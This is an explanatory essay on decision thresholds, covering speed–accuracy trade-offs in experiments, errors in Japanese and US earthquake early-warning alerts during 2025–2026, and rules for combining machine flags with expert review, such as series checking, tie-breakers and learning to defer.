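People with several decisions to make also have to divide their time between them. In *The allocation of time in decision-making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) asked participants to make 27 choices, with real consequences, between rewards at different dates. They reasoned that someone who allocates time optimally should decide faster when one option is clearly better. A model built on this idea explained 54 percent of the variance in average decision time.

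But people would also decide faster on clear choices if they used the same threshold every time and did no planning. Suppose that the drift equals the difference in value between the two options, and the noise and the threshold are both 1. When the options differ by 2, a decision takes 0.48 units of time on average and gains 0.96 compared with tossing a coin. When they differ by 0.2, it takes about twice as long (0.99 units) and gains about a fiftieth as much (0.02).

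Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, found that people waste time like this. Their participants spent too long on problems where the options differed little in reward, and did not respond to incentives to save their time for problems where more was at stake. When the researchers cut off decisions that were taking too long, the participants divided their time better. This evidence is more convincing than a comparison with a fitted model, because a time limit only removes possibilities and so could not have helped anyone who was already using their time well.

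Time limits are a good remedy only when the hard choices matter least, which is not true of a scan that is hard to read. They can also do harm. In *The impact of time limitation*, Conte, Scarsini and Sürücü (2016) had people choose which of two queues to join under different time allowances. A substantial proportion behaved consistently throughout, but others did worse under a limit. The presence of a limit, rather than its strictness, impaired them. An organisation that introduces a cut-off should therefore check its effect on individual staff, since a better average could hide people who have become worse.

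People can also err by working too fast. In a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, Bhui found that information about completion times influenced how long people were willing to persevere in a laboratory task that required sustained work. Once they passed the point they had come to expect, they sped up, did worse work and earned less. So someone who is too careful at the start of a shift may become too hasty once it runs longer than expected.

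### From seconds to days

Most of these experiments involve decisions that take a few seconds or less. Duggins and Eliasmith (2024), in *A Spiking Neural Model of Decision Making and the Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off*, report that Klaus Fiedler and colleagues have questioned whether such perceptual tasks are a good guide to deliberate decisions. Perceptual tasks rarely require people to reflect consciously, weigh risks at length or search for more information. Differences in performance may also reflect how well people see and pay attention, rather than how they decide.

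Fiedler's group therefore used a task that depends less on perception, in which 55 participants picked the better of two stocks. Every half second, the screen showed whether one of the stocks had gone up or down, and participants could choose whenever they liked. The next problem began immediately after each choice, and the reward depended on how many correct choices they made in the time allowed. Most participants still put too much emphasis on accuracy.

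Caution in such a task leads to far fewer correct choices overall, because the extra time could be spent on the next problem. If each piece of evidence is right 70 percent of the time, like the readings in the earlier example, answering after one piece gives 0.70 correct choices per piece of evidence. Waiting until one answer leads by two gives only about 0.25. These figures leave out the time needed to press the keys, so they make waiting look somewhat worse than it is.

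The stock task makes it more likely that excess caution is not limited to tasks with dots and asterisks. But the task was still short, with 20 pieces of evidence taking only ten seconds to view, and an error meant only a missed reward. The best threshold is higher when a wrong decision harms a patient or leaves a town without a warning, so the same level of caution that is excessive when playing for cents may be about right there, or even too low. People probably also wait longer in professional work when errors are more serious, because anyone who cares about the result would. The size of the excess caution doesn't carry over, because researchers can only measure it against a stated goal. Even in the laboratory, that goal is often missing. *Time-varying decision boundaries* (2017) points out that many experimenters just tell people to be as fast and accurate as possible, which leaves it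 unclear what participants are trying to maximise.

Professionals who decide over days also have fewer chances to learn. The Princeton participants heard a beep after every correct answer, and the high earners adjusted to a new delay within about 20 problems. Someone who makes one comparable decision a week needs nearly five months to make 20, and may never find out how some of them turned out. Uneven feedback can also shift when people act: an official who hears about every false alarm but seldom about a miss has reason to wait longer each time, while one who hears only about misses has reason to act sooner. Neither can tell from experience alone whether the threshold is right. When a professional starts from a machine's estimate, seeing it can also change their judgement.

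## How wrong are earthquake and tsunami alerts in their first seconds?

Earthquake warnings must go out too quickly for an expert to check the automated estimate first. In June and July 2026, Japan issued seven public warnings, each about four to ten seconds after the first sensor detected the earthquake. Their forecasts of the strongest shaking ranged from one step too high to three steps too low on Japan's ten-step scale. Errors can be much larger, as in October 2026, when the same system estimated the magnitude of a distant 6.9 earthquake at 9.9.

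### From the first waves to the alert

An earthquake sends out P waves, which travel at about 6 km per second and are usually weak, and S waves, which travel at about 3.5 km per second and cause most of the strong shaking. A sensor 12 km from the epicentre detects the P waves after two seconds. If the software needs three more seconds to send an alert, a town 70 km from the epicentre gets 15 seconds' warning before the S waves arrive. Anyone within about 17 km of the epicentre feels the S waves before the alert arrives.

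The Japanese earthquake warning system and ShakeAlert, its counterpart on the west coast of the United States, estimate an earthquake's location and magnitude, then use a formula fitted to past earthquakes to forecast the shaking at each place. They alert places where the expected shaking exceeds a threshold (Minson, Meier and colleagues, *The limits of earthquake early warning*, 2018). Japan sets its thresholds by intensity, which measures the shaking at one place, unlike magnitude, which measures the size of the earthquake itself. The Japanese intensity scale runs from 0 to 7, with 5 and 6 each split into a lower and an upper step. Japan issues a public warning when the forecast reaches "5-lower" anywhere, and the warning covers every area that can expect at least a 4, according to NOWnews' *日史上首度！氣象廳地震警報烏龍* (2026).

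The Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2026) compares forecasts with observations for June, and the agency's July edition does the same for the following month.

| Date | Magnitude | Seconds from detection to warning | Strongest shaking forecast | Strongest shaking observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | 5.5 | 10.2 | 5-lower | 5-lower |
| 25 June | 7.2 | 4.7 | 5-lower | 6-upper |
| 26 June | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5-lower | 6-lower |
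| 28 June | 6.1 | no warning | 4 | 5-lower |
| 1 July | 5.1 | 6.9 | 5-lower | 4 |
| 28 July, 16:27 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 6-upper | 7 |
| 28 July, 17:08 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 5-upper | 5-lower |
| 28 July, 19:03 | 4.2 | no warning | 4 | 5-lower |
| 29 July | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5-lower | 5-lower |

Eight of these nine earthquakes reached 5-lower, and six of the eight led to a warning. The two misses and the one false alarm were each wrong by one step. The largest error was on 25 June, when the warning forecast shaking that makes objects fall from shelves, but people near the coast of Iwate felt shaking that can throw them to the ground. Two months is too short a period to establish a typical error, but validation requires a list like this one, which includes the earthquakes for which no warning went out.

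### Why the magnitude is unknown at first

A large earthquake begins like a small one. The fault starts to break at one point, and the break spreads at a few kilometres per second until it stops. Minson and colleagues cite a comparison of shallow earthquakes between magnitudes 4 and 8 that found no difference in how they began. Japan's estimates for three large earthquakes also tracked the energy already released, with a short lag, and the software could not predict how large the earthquakes would become.

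How long one has to wait follows from how long a fault takes to break. For a roughly circular break, Minson and colleagues use

T = (8.47 M₀ / (Δσ β³))^(1/3),

where M₀ is the seismic moment, a physical measure of the earthquake's size, Δσ is the drop in stress on the fault and β is the speed of the S waves. One step in magnitude multiplies M₀ by 10^1.5 and therefore T by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. A magnitude 5 earthquake takes about one second, a 6.7 about eight and an 8 about 36.

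Alert systems can estimate an earthquake's final magnitude about halfway through the rupture, because the rate at which an earthquake releases its seismic moment tends to rise and fall symmetrically. If the rate is still rising after three seconds, the earthquake will probably last at least six, which means a magnitude of at least 6.5 or so.

Suppose someone 100 km from the epicentre wants an alert for light shaking, at 2 percent of the acceleration of gravity (2%g). An earthquake must reach about magnitude 6.7 to shake the ground that much at that distance, and an ideal system could recognise one that large after four seconds. The S waves take almost 29 seconds to arrive, so the warning time is about 25 seconds. Someone 65 km away who wants an alert only for strong shaking, at 10%g, has to wait about 18 seconds for the system to recognise a magnitude 8, and by then the S waves are arriving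 too.

Warnings of strong shaking can come late even when a great earthquake starts far from a city. Minson and colleagues simulated a magnitude 8 earthquake on the San Andreas fault that begins off northern California and breaks southwards towards San Francisco. After 20 seconds it has reached magnitude 7, and the forecast shaking for the city is only 2%g, though the actual shaking eventually reaches 46%g. A forecast of 20%g becomes possible after 67 seconds, which gives residents about eight seconds of warning. An alert threshold of 10%g would give them 19 seconds, 5%g would give 33, and 2%g would give 48.

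These times are upper limits because the simulation assumes instant, error-free information about the state of the fault. If sensors, computers and phones take two seconds and getting under a desk takes three, a warning of less than five seconds is useless. Most earthquakes that reach magnitude 7 off northern California stop growing at that size or soon after. To get 48 seconds of warning in the rare catastrophe, residents who act at 2%g must also act in all the cases where little follows.

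### How low to set the threshold

Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) show in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* that even a system that knew the final magnitude at once would send no alert for most of the earthquakes that cause damage if it alerted only when it expected damage. This is because two earthquakes of the same magnitude at the same distance can shake the ground very differently, with a standard deviation of about a factor of two.

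In a simulation of ten million earthquakes, a warning system alerted a user whenever the expected shaking exceeded 20%g, the level above which the user would suffer damage. The system missed 72 percent of the damaging earthquakes, and 31 percent of its alerts were false.

The misses outnumber the false alarms because earthquakes one magnitude lower are ten times as common but shake the ground half as hard. Many earthquakes therefore always have expected shaking just below the threshold. Only a small share of these turn out unexpectedly strong, but they still outnumber the few earthquakes with expected shaking above the threshold.

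The remedy is to act on a lower probability, and how much lower depends on what a false alarm costs. Let r be the preventable damage divided by the cost of acting, c the share of damaging earthquakes that the system catches, and v the predictive value of its alerts. The formula that Minson and colleagues use for the share of losses avoided then becomes

share avoided = c × (1 − 1/(rv)).

The table applies it to the rates from their simulation.

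| Probability of damage that triggers an alert | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Losses avoided, r = 100 | Losses avoided, r = 5 | Losses avoided, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | **8%** |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | **24%** | −49% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | **80%** | 4% | −116% |

Someone who only has to get under a desk belongs in the column for r = 100, or even further to the left, and should accept that four alerts out of five are false. Minson and colleagues' example for r = 5 is a printer who loses $1,000 if the presses jam in strong shaking and can prevent this by stopping them, which costs $200. The printer does best by stopping the presses when the probability of strong shaking reaches a threshold somewhere between 5 and 50 percent. At r = 2, acting on every 10 percent chance is much worse than having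 no warning system. These results agree with the cost-loss rule, which says to act when the probability exceeds 1/r. A nuclear power station may get no benefit from alerts, because an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

A single national threshold therefore can't suit everyone. As a compromise for ShakeAlert, Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, favour thresholds that produce as many correct alerts as possible while keeping most precautionary alerts to places where people will probably feel something. Someone who feels slight shaking after an alert at least knows there was an earthquake. Californians would also get few false alarms in absolute terms. PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* puts the number at about four a decade in places where damaging shaking comes about twice a decade.

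The calculation makes low thresholds look better than they are because it assumes that every alert arrives in time and that a false alarm does no harm beyond that of the action taken. If false alarms make people ignore the next alert, c falls with each one, and the best threshold is higher than the table shows. Unlike real systems, the simulated one also makes no mistakes about the earthquake itself.

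### Three false alarms

At 12:38 p.m. on 16 October 2026, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake occurred 160 km below the surface near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. Two minutes later, the Japan Meteorological Agency's system warned the public from Hokkaido to central Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake in the Kuril Islands. The estimate was three units too high, the same error as at Yibin. The system forecast shaking of up to 7, the top of the intensity scale, in Hokkaido and parts of the north-east. The Straits Times' *Japan's weather agency cancels mistakenly issued 9.9-magnitude quake alert, transit disrupted* reports that the strongest shaking recorded in Japan was 1, in the city of Hakodate. The agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes, the first time it had cancelled a public warning.

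A magnitude formula estimates an earthquake's size from the shaking at the sensors, and the same shaking implies a larger earthquake if it comes from further away. According to UDN's *日地震速報誤判9.9強震*, the system first placed the earthquake further from Japan than it was and applied a formula meant for earthquakes in Japan, which gave an inflated magnitude of 9.9. It then wrongly placed the earthquake much closer but kept the 9.9, so the shaking it calculated was too strong even for an earthquake of that magnitude.

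The agency had already introduced safeguards against both errors. After a false warning in 2020 for an earthquake near the island of Torishima, it stopped using sensors more than 700 km from the estimated source to calculate magnitude. Jiji Press's *Programming Errors behind False Oct. Quake Warning in Japan* reports that this setting was lost in a system update in 2022. Lianhe Zaobao reported that in October the system used data from about 1,800 km away. The second safeguard, from 2023, was supposed to make the system use the same location for magnitude and shaking, but Jiji Press's Japanese report says the agency had not fully built it into the program.

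The system ran for four years without a protection that the agency believed it had. The agency could hardly have noticed this from the system's record over those years, because the filter matters only for distant earthquakes. It would probably have found the omission in an afternoon if it had replayed the Torishima recordings after the update. There was also a hint in June 2026, when the Japan Meteorological Agency explained in a notice that waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Philippines had led the system to forecast a local earthquake of magnitude 5.4 in north-eastern Japan, although nobody in Japan had felt anything. That forecast did not reach the level of a public warning, and the agency said it would look into better ways of recognising distant earthquakes.

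The October estimate became less accurate with time. Récord's *¿Sismo de 9.9 en Japón?* (2026), which draws on the agency's log, reports that the first estimates were between 6.2 and 7.6, and that the 9.9 appeared more than a minute after detection. A rule against sudden jumps might have stopped it, and so might a ceiling, since the largest earthquake ever recorded was a 9.5. But estimates for real earthquakes also climb quickly, so a rule against jumps will sometimes hold back the warnings that matter most.

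Just after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert alerted phones in Nevada and across northern California to a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, but there was no earthquake. The Los Angeles Times article *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in California, Nevada* quotes a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who called it the system's first alert for an earthquake that didn't happen, after 170 for real ones.

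One false alert in 171 is a rate of 0.6 percent, but because this is based on a single event, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent. An alert counts as false only if no earthquake happened, so the other 170 include some that were badly wrong in other ways. In 2021, ShakeAlert estimated the magnitude of an earthquake near Lake Tahoe as 6 when it was 4.7, partly because the earthquake was at the edge of the network.

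ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors, spaced about 20 km apart, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). This stops a passing lorry from setting off an alert. But the US Geological Survey, which runs ShakeAlert, says in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) that the system had received data from five seismometers and that a combination of issues caused the false alert in Nevada. A Berkeley scientist suspected a data transmission problem in a group of Nevada stations, and the head of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory suspected a faulty power system at one of them. If they are right, the sensors' errors were not independent, and requiring data from four of them gave much less protection than it seemed to.

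In March 2026, the Geological Survey's automatic detection system listed several more earthquakes that had not happened, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, at places from Yreka in the far north of California to Fresno County. SFist reports that no phones sounded this time. According to KQED, the Californian warning app MyShake sounds only at magnitude 4.5 or above. The false detections did little harm because alerting people required a higher magnitude than listing an earthquake on a web page.

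### Estimates that were too low

An agency can withdraw a tsunami alert that was too strong, but once the waves have arrived it is too late to make up for one that was too weak.

The agency's first magnitude estimate for the Tohoku earthquake of 11 March 2011 was 7.9, and the final one was 9.0, which corresponds to about 45 times as much energy. The first estimate was too low partly because the earthquake was still growing. By the formula above, a magnitude 9 takes nearly two minutes. But Minson and colleagues show that the early-warning estimate then levelled off near 8 because the system used too narrow a band of frequencies to measure anything larger, so waiting longer would not have corrected that part of the error.

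The same mistake made the first forecasts of the tsunami's height too low in 2011. To save time, the Japan Meteorological Agency bases its first tsunami warning on seismometer readings and doesn't wait for anyone to observe a wave. An agency announcement from September 2025 confirms that it still uses this method.

A tsunami forecast that is too low can be worse than none. People who feel violent shaking near the sea will probably head for high ground if they hear no forecast, but a predicted wave height below the local sea wall gives them a reason to stay. A tsunami usually takes minutes to arrive, so there is time to correct the first forecast, but the correction has to reach people who have already decided what to do, and the power may have failed by then.

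Google's warning system, which detects earthquakes with the motion sensors in Android phones, underestimated the earthquakes in Türkiye in February 2023. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replays the recordings of the first, a magnitude 7.8, through a conventional network system. S waves travelling at 3.5 km per second took 38 seconds to reach one of the network's stations, in Antakya, 133 km from the epicentre, so there was time for a useful warning. In the replay, alerts for weak and for light shaking arrived at almost the same moment, so lowering the threshold from light to weak would have gained people hardly any time. When an earthquake grows this fast, the most important thing is that the early magnitude estimate is high enough to trigger an alert.

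The Japanese warning of 25 June 2026 is a milder case of the same error, with a forecast three steps too low. The low forecast made no difference to anyone who acts on every warning, but a railway or factory that acts only on a forecast of 5-upper or more would have kept running.

### What people and agencies did afterwards

On 16 October, most people who received the Japanese warning seem to have paused rather than panicked. Some in Tokyo stopped to look at their phones and see whether the shaking was starting, according to Blu Radio's *Por error, Japón lanzó alerta por el terremoto más devastador* (2026). In Sapporo, 14 trams halted for several minutes. Bullet trains between Shin-Yokohama and Toyohashi also stopped for about 15 minutes, although the operator said that night that the warning was not the direct cause. The cancellation also sounded an alarm, which startled some people again.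 After the Nevada alert, Lyon County had to ask residents not to call the emergency number, 2 News Nevada (2025) reported.

These reactions show the disruption a false alarm causes on the day. Whether the same people will take cover next time matters more, but a news report from that afternoon can't show that. Minson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no robust research on what members of the public want or expect from earthquake warnings. They suggest that false alerts might even serve as drills. That is plausible when slight shaking follows the alert and confirms that the system detected a real earthquake, but less so when an alert for a magnitude 9.9 earthquake is followed by no shaking.

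An accident in Japan may make it possible to measure how a false alarm affects people's response to the next warning. The mobile operator NTT Docomo failed to deliver October's false warning to its customers because of a fault of its own, Jiji Press reported on 16 October. If customers of other networks respond less to the next real warning than Docomo's customers in the same towns, the false alarm is a likely reason. The comparison would be imprecise because many Docomo customers heard the warning on television or from loudspeakers, but it would measure behaviour instead of opinions.

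The agencies have mostly fixed the specific fault each time. The Japanese agency corrected both programming errors, added countermeasures and promised to manage its programs better, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's false 9.9-magnitude quake alert in October caused by programming issues*. ShakeAlert's operators removed the suspect Nevada stations from the system.

Earlier errors in Japan had led to similar repairs. In August 2025 the system briefly estimated a magnitude 4.6 earthquake at 6.4. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025) explains that readings from two seabed stations went out of range, and the software held the last acceleration value for several seconds. The software calculates magnitude from ground displacement, which it gets by integrating acceleration twice. A constant acceleration a gives a displacement of ½at², so the apparent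 movement kept growing without any new readings. The agency widened its checks to a corrected range and put the stations back into use a week later. In 2016, the system had combined noise at one inland station with a real magnitude 5.3 earthquake elsewhere into a single estimate of 7.2, according to the agency's *10月20日11時49分頃の千葉県北東部を震源とする地震に関する緊急地震速報（予報）について* (2016). The agency was already developing a method that could separate the two.

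Such repairs prevent the same error from recurring, as long as the next update doesn't undo them. A more general remedy is to require more confirmation before sending an alert. After the Nevada alert, five members of Congress asked the Geological Survey whether it was considering additional verification (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry*, 2025). But P waves take more than three seconds to travel between stations 20 km apart, so waiting for more distant stations could use up much of a warning that often lasts only about ten seconds.

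Another approach, a Japanese method called PLUM, forecasts the shaking at a place from the shaking that nearby sensors have already measured, so errors in the estimated location or magnitude don't affect it. On 9 November 2025 it was the sole basis for a public warning about a magnitude 6.9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan. The magnitude field in the Japan Meteorological Agency's timed record holds a fixed placeholder of 1.0. But PLUM can't forecast anything until the shaking reaches a sensor, and its first report came 68 seconds after the earthquake began. The strongest shaking was intensity 4, at least one step below the level required for a public warning.

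## How can a fast estimate and a slower analysis be combined?

An earthquake alert goes out before any expert could check it, but a radiologist can look at a flagged scan the same day, and a moderator can restore a deleted post. Where there is time for both a fast estimate and a slower analysis, an organisation must decide which cases go to the machine, the expert or both, when to act, and who can reverse the action. Four arrangements are common.

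| Arrangement | Who sees what | When action begins | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | The machine sees every case | At once | Nobody |
| Series | The machine sees every case, the expert only the flagged ones | After the expert confirms a flag | The expert can dismiss a flag, but nobody looks again at a cleared case |
| Parallel | Both see every case | After both have answered, or at the first flag if one is enough | Each can block the other's flag if both must agree, and neither can if one is enough |
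| Provisional action | The machine sees every case, the expert the flagged ones | At once | The expert can withdraw the action |

In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 cases are real, and the machine correctly classifies 90 percent of both the real cases and the others. The expert catches 95 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 3 percent of the others. We assume for now that their errors are independent, so the expert is no more likely to be wrong about a case that the machine got wrong.

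| Rule | Real cases caught | False alarms | Predictive value | Cases the expert reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90 | 990 | 8% | 0 |
| Expert alone | 95 | 297 | 24% | 10,000 |
| Parallel, both must agree | 85.5 | 30 | 74% | 10,000 |
| Parallel, either suffices | 99.5 | 1,257 | 7% | 10,000 |
| Series | 85.5 | 30 | 74% | 1,080 |

If the fast estimate and the slower analysis must both flag a case to raise an alarm, they catch an average of 100 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 real cases and raise 9,900 × 0.10 × 0.03, or about 30, false alarms. If either flag is enough, they miss an average of only 0.5 real cases, but false alarms rise to 9,900 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.97), or about 1,257.

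The series arrangement gives the same result as a parallel one in which both must flag a case, with about a ninth of the reading. Once the machine has cleared a case, the expert's opinion can't change the outcome. If either flag suffices, the expert can skip the 1,080 cases that the machine has flagged. A full parallel arrangement is therefore worth the extra reading only if the organisation uses the two answers for something else, such as measuring how often they differ or calling in another person when they do.

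The best rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If expert time is free and a miss is less than 28 times as bad, both the estimate and the expert should have to flag a case. Between 28 and 213 times, the expert should decide alone, and above 213, a flag from either should be enough. Expert time is rarely free, though. If each expert reading counts a tenth as much as a false alarm, the series arrangement remains best until a miss is about 122 times as bad as a false alarm.

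An organisation can also lower the machine's threshold for flagging a case when an expert checks its flags. Suppose the machine then catches 98 percent of the real cases but also flags 30 percent of the others. On its own, it would raise 2,970 false alarms. If an expert reads the 3,068 cases it flags, the two together catch 93 real cases and raise 89 false alarms. A threshold that suits a machine working alone is therefore often too high for one that works with an expert.

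Economists have studied the same two rules in firms. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, consider managers who each approve a project with probability p. Two managers approve it with probability p² if both must agree and p(2 − p) if either can approve it alone. Firms that require agreement reject more good projects but accept fewer bad ones, so neither rule is better in general. Their later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), weighs the benefit of more evaluation against its cost, and works out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree.

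Letting either judge raise the alarm is risky if one of them is unreliable and quick to do so. Martinez-Moyano (2009), in *Improving Performance in Detection Systems*, simulated pairs of security screeners who learned from their mistakes, where 13.6 percent of cases warranted an alarm. When the two screeners were alike and the environment was predictable, they were wrong in 7.4 percent of cases if either could raise the alarm and in 5.3 percent if both had to agree. When one was less reliable and started with a much lower threshold, the error rate was 36 percent if either could raise the alarm, compared with 13.6 percent for never raising it. Requiring agreement cut the error rate to 7 percent, but with this unequal pair that was no better than the more reliable screener working alone.

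### When the expert and the machine err on the same cases

A fast estimate and a slower analysis are often not independent, although it is convenient to assume they are. A harmless shadow that software flags as a tumour may also look like one to a radiologist, and a radiologist who has seen the flag may be more likely to accept it.

Suppose the expert accepts 30 percent of the machine's false flags. In series, the false alarms then rise from about 30 to 297, and the predictive value falls from 74 to 22 percent. A test of the expert alone may not reveal the problem, because an expert who wrongly flags 3 percent of 9,900 cases raises 297 false alarms, and the machine may have wrongly flagged all of those cases too.

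Much weaker overlap already does damage. If the machine wrongly flags a share f of the unreal cases and the expert a share g, the share that both wrongly flag is

fg + r√(f(1 − f)g(1 − g)),

where r is the correlation between their errors. With f at 10 percent and g at 3 percent, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the false alarms from 30 to 80. The complete overlap in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.53.

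Overlap also makes it less useful to act on a flag from either one. If the five real cases that the expert misses are all among the ten that the machine misses, the two together catch 95, the same number as the expert alone. They also raise 990 false alarms, 693 more than the expert's 297.

Two judges help each other most when they make different mistakes, which is a reason to be careful with uniform training. Martinez-Moyano describes such training as highly regarded in many agencies. It can raise the minimum standard of screeners, but it may also teach them to miss the same things.

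To find out how far the errors overlap, an organisation needs experts to judge some cases without seeing the machine's answer, including some that it cleared. When real cases are rare, the experts have to judge many cleared cases to find any that the machine missed. Only 10 of the 8,920 cleared cases in the example are real, so a random sample of 500 would more likely than not contain none of them.

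### Acting first and correcting later

With provisional action, the organisation acts on all 1,080 flags immediately and the expert reviews them afterwards. If the errors are independent, the final result is the same as in series, with 85.5 real cases and 30 false alarms. The 90 real cases among the flags get help earlier than they would in series, but the action taken on the 990 false alarms stays in place until the expert reviews them.

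Suppose each hour of delay in a real case does harm d, and each hour of needless action in a false one does harm c. Acting immediately then prevents 90d of harm an hour and causes 990c, so it is worthwhile only if d is more than 11 times c. c may be small enough when the action is a temporary hold on a suspicious bank transfer, but may be too large when a ward has to isolate every flagged patient.

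The length of the wait doesn't affect this comparison, because the gain and the cost both grow in proportion to it, but it does matter if starting and withdrawing an action has a fixed cost. Suppose this fixed cost is 2 for each false alarm, c is 1 and d is 20. Acting early then gains 810 an hour but costs 1,980 at the outset, so it is worthwhile only if the expert needs more than about two and a half hours.

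False alarms can stand for a long time when there are many flags to review. At two minutes a case, 1,080 flags take 36 hours to review. If they all arrive together and one expert works through them without a break, a false alarm stands for 18 hours on average. With six experts, the average falls to three hours. An organisation that allows only for the two minutes of reading will badly underestimate the harm of acting before the review.

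The review also makes errors of its own. On average, the expert wrongly withdraws the action in 4.5 of the 90 real cases.

### A second person to settle disagreements

Disagreement between the machine and the expert is a sign that a case needs more attention. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule based on this idea. A person and a machine judge each case independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case.

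If people are right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m and all errors are independent, then

accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m,

people per case = 1 + h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m.

The accuracy formula adds up the three ways to reach a correct answer. The first person and the machine can both be right, or only one of the two can be right and the second person agrees with that one. If the machine and both people are each right 80 percent of the time, the accuracy is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128 = 89.6 percent, and each case takes 1.32 people on average. A vote among three people that stops as soon as two agree is equally accurate but takes 2.32 people per case.

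The rule overturns the machine's answer only when both people contradict it, so it is more accurate than the machine alone only if two people who agree are right more often than the machine. Two independent people who are each right 80 percent of the time are right in 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94 percent, of the cases where they agree. Adding them raises the accuracy of a machine that is right 90 percent of the time to 92.8 percent, but lowers that of a 95 percent accurate machine to 94.4 percent. If the second person repeats the first person's answer half the time, their agreement is weaker evidence, and adding them helps only if the machine is right less than 86 percent of the time.

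In the example with 10,000 cases, adding a second expert as good as the first would raise the number of real cases caught to 98.8, with about 67 false alarms. This is better than one expert alone on both counts, for only 12 percent more reading. But the result depends heavily on the experts' errors being independent of the machine's. If each expert accepts 30 percent of the machine's false flags and makes no other false alarms, the first expert confirms 297 of the 990, and the second confirms 30 percent of the remaining 693. The total is about 505, compared with 297 for a single expert who ignores the machine, because each false flag now has two chances to be confirmed.

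Berger and colleagues applied the tie-breaker rule to ten existing datasets, containing 41,809 choices by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They compared the rule with the usual practice, in which one person decides after seeing the machine's advice. The rule was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the datasets were pooled. It needed 1.20 to 1.49 people per case.

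The gain came from cases where the machine was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw the machine's correct advice but disagreed with it adopted it only 34 percent of the time, whereas an independent second person reached the correct answer 71 percent of the time. Advised people did better when the machine was wrong and they were right. They kept their correct answer 80 percent of the time, while the second person rejected the machine's answer only 47 percent of the time. The machine was right in disagreements that made up 21 percent of all cases and wrong in those that made up 13 percent, so the rule gained about 7.8 percentage points from the first group and lost about 4.3 from the second.

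The 47 percent figure also shows how much the errors overlap. When the machine was wrong and one person had spotted it, another person working independently still made the machine's mistake more than half the time. These people had not seen the machine's answer, so the overlap must come from the cases themselves.

The study simulated the rule by combining answers from people who had worked alone, rather than testing it in live work, so the tie-breakers didn't know that a case was in dispute. A real tie-breaker would know, and might take more care or guess which side the machine was on. The rule also used up to half a person more per case than the practice it was compared with, and some of its advantage may come from that extra work.

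The rule does worst when people are poor at the task. In the hotel review dataset, people who tried to pick out fake reviews were right 51 percent of the time and the machine 87 percent. The formula gives the rule an accuracy of about 70 percent there, since the second person is barely more accurate than chance. Some participants saw the machine's answer along with an explanation or a statement of its accuracy, and in three of these conditions they did better than the rule. The rule did better in 11 of the 16 comparisons with explained advice.

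The tie-breaker's skill matters too. Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by skill in the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice. People in the lowest third did 17 points better with a tie-breaker from the top third than with the machine's advice. With a tie-breaker from the lowest third, people at every level did slightly worse than with advice. A hospital should therefore give the disputed cases to its senior doctors, who would see only a fifth to a half of all cases.

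Much the same group had already compared the rule with a vote among three people in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). In all six datasets, the rule was more accurate than the vote, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the machine alone. Two people who agreed were evidently not reliable enough to overrule these machines, partly because people tend to make the same errors. In five of the six datasets, people's answers agreed more closely with one another than with the machine's, even after allowing for chance.

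If only accuracy mattered, the organisation should have left the decisions in those six datasets to the machine. The case for keeping people involved is that someone must be accountable for the decision, and that a machine may fail badly on cases unlike those it was tested on. The datasets can't show how well people would protect against such failures.

The tie-breaker rule also lets an organisation choose its mix of false alarms and missed cases by moving the machine's threshold. If the machine flags every case, a flag from either person is enough to raise the alarm, and if it flags none, both people must flag the case. Thresholds in between give intermediate results, while a vote among three people offers only one mix.

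### Handing over the cases that the expert judges better

An organisation can also divide the cases before any expert has looked at them. In *learning to defer*, the software decides most cases itself and hands over those that the expert would judge better. Developers typically train it on past cases with both the correct answers and the experts' answers. They penalise the machine's errors on the cases it keeps, the expert's errors on the cases it hands over, and the use of expert time. Handing over a case is worthwhile if

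(machine's error probability − expert's error probability) × loss from an error > cost of asking the expert.

On the 10,000 cases, the machine makes 1,000 errors, of which 990 are false alarms and 10 are misses. Suppose 840 of these errors fall on 2,000 cases that the software can flag as hard, and that the expert would make 140 errors on the same cases. If the expert decides these 2,000 cases and the machine decides the rest, the expert makes 140 errors and the machine 160, for a total of 300. The expert working alone would make 302 errors and would read five times as many cases.

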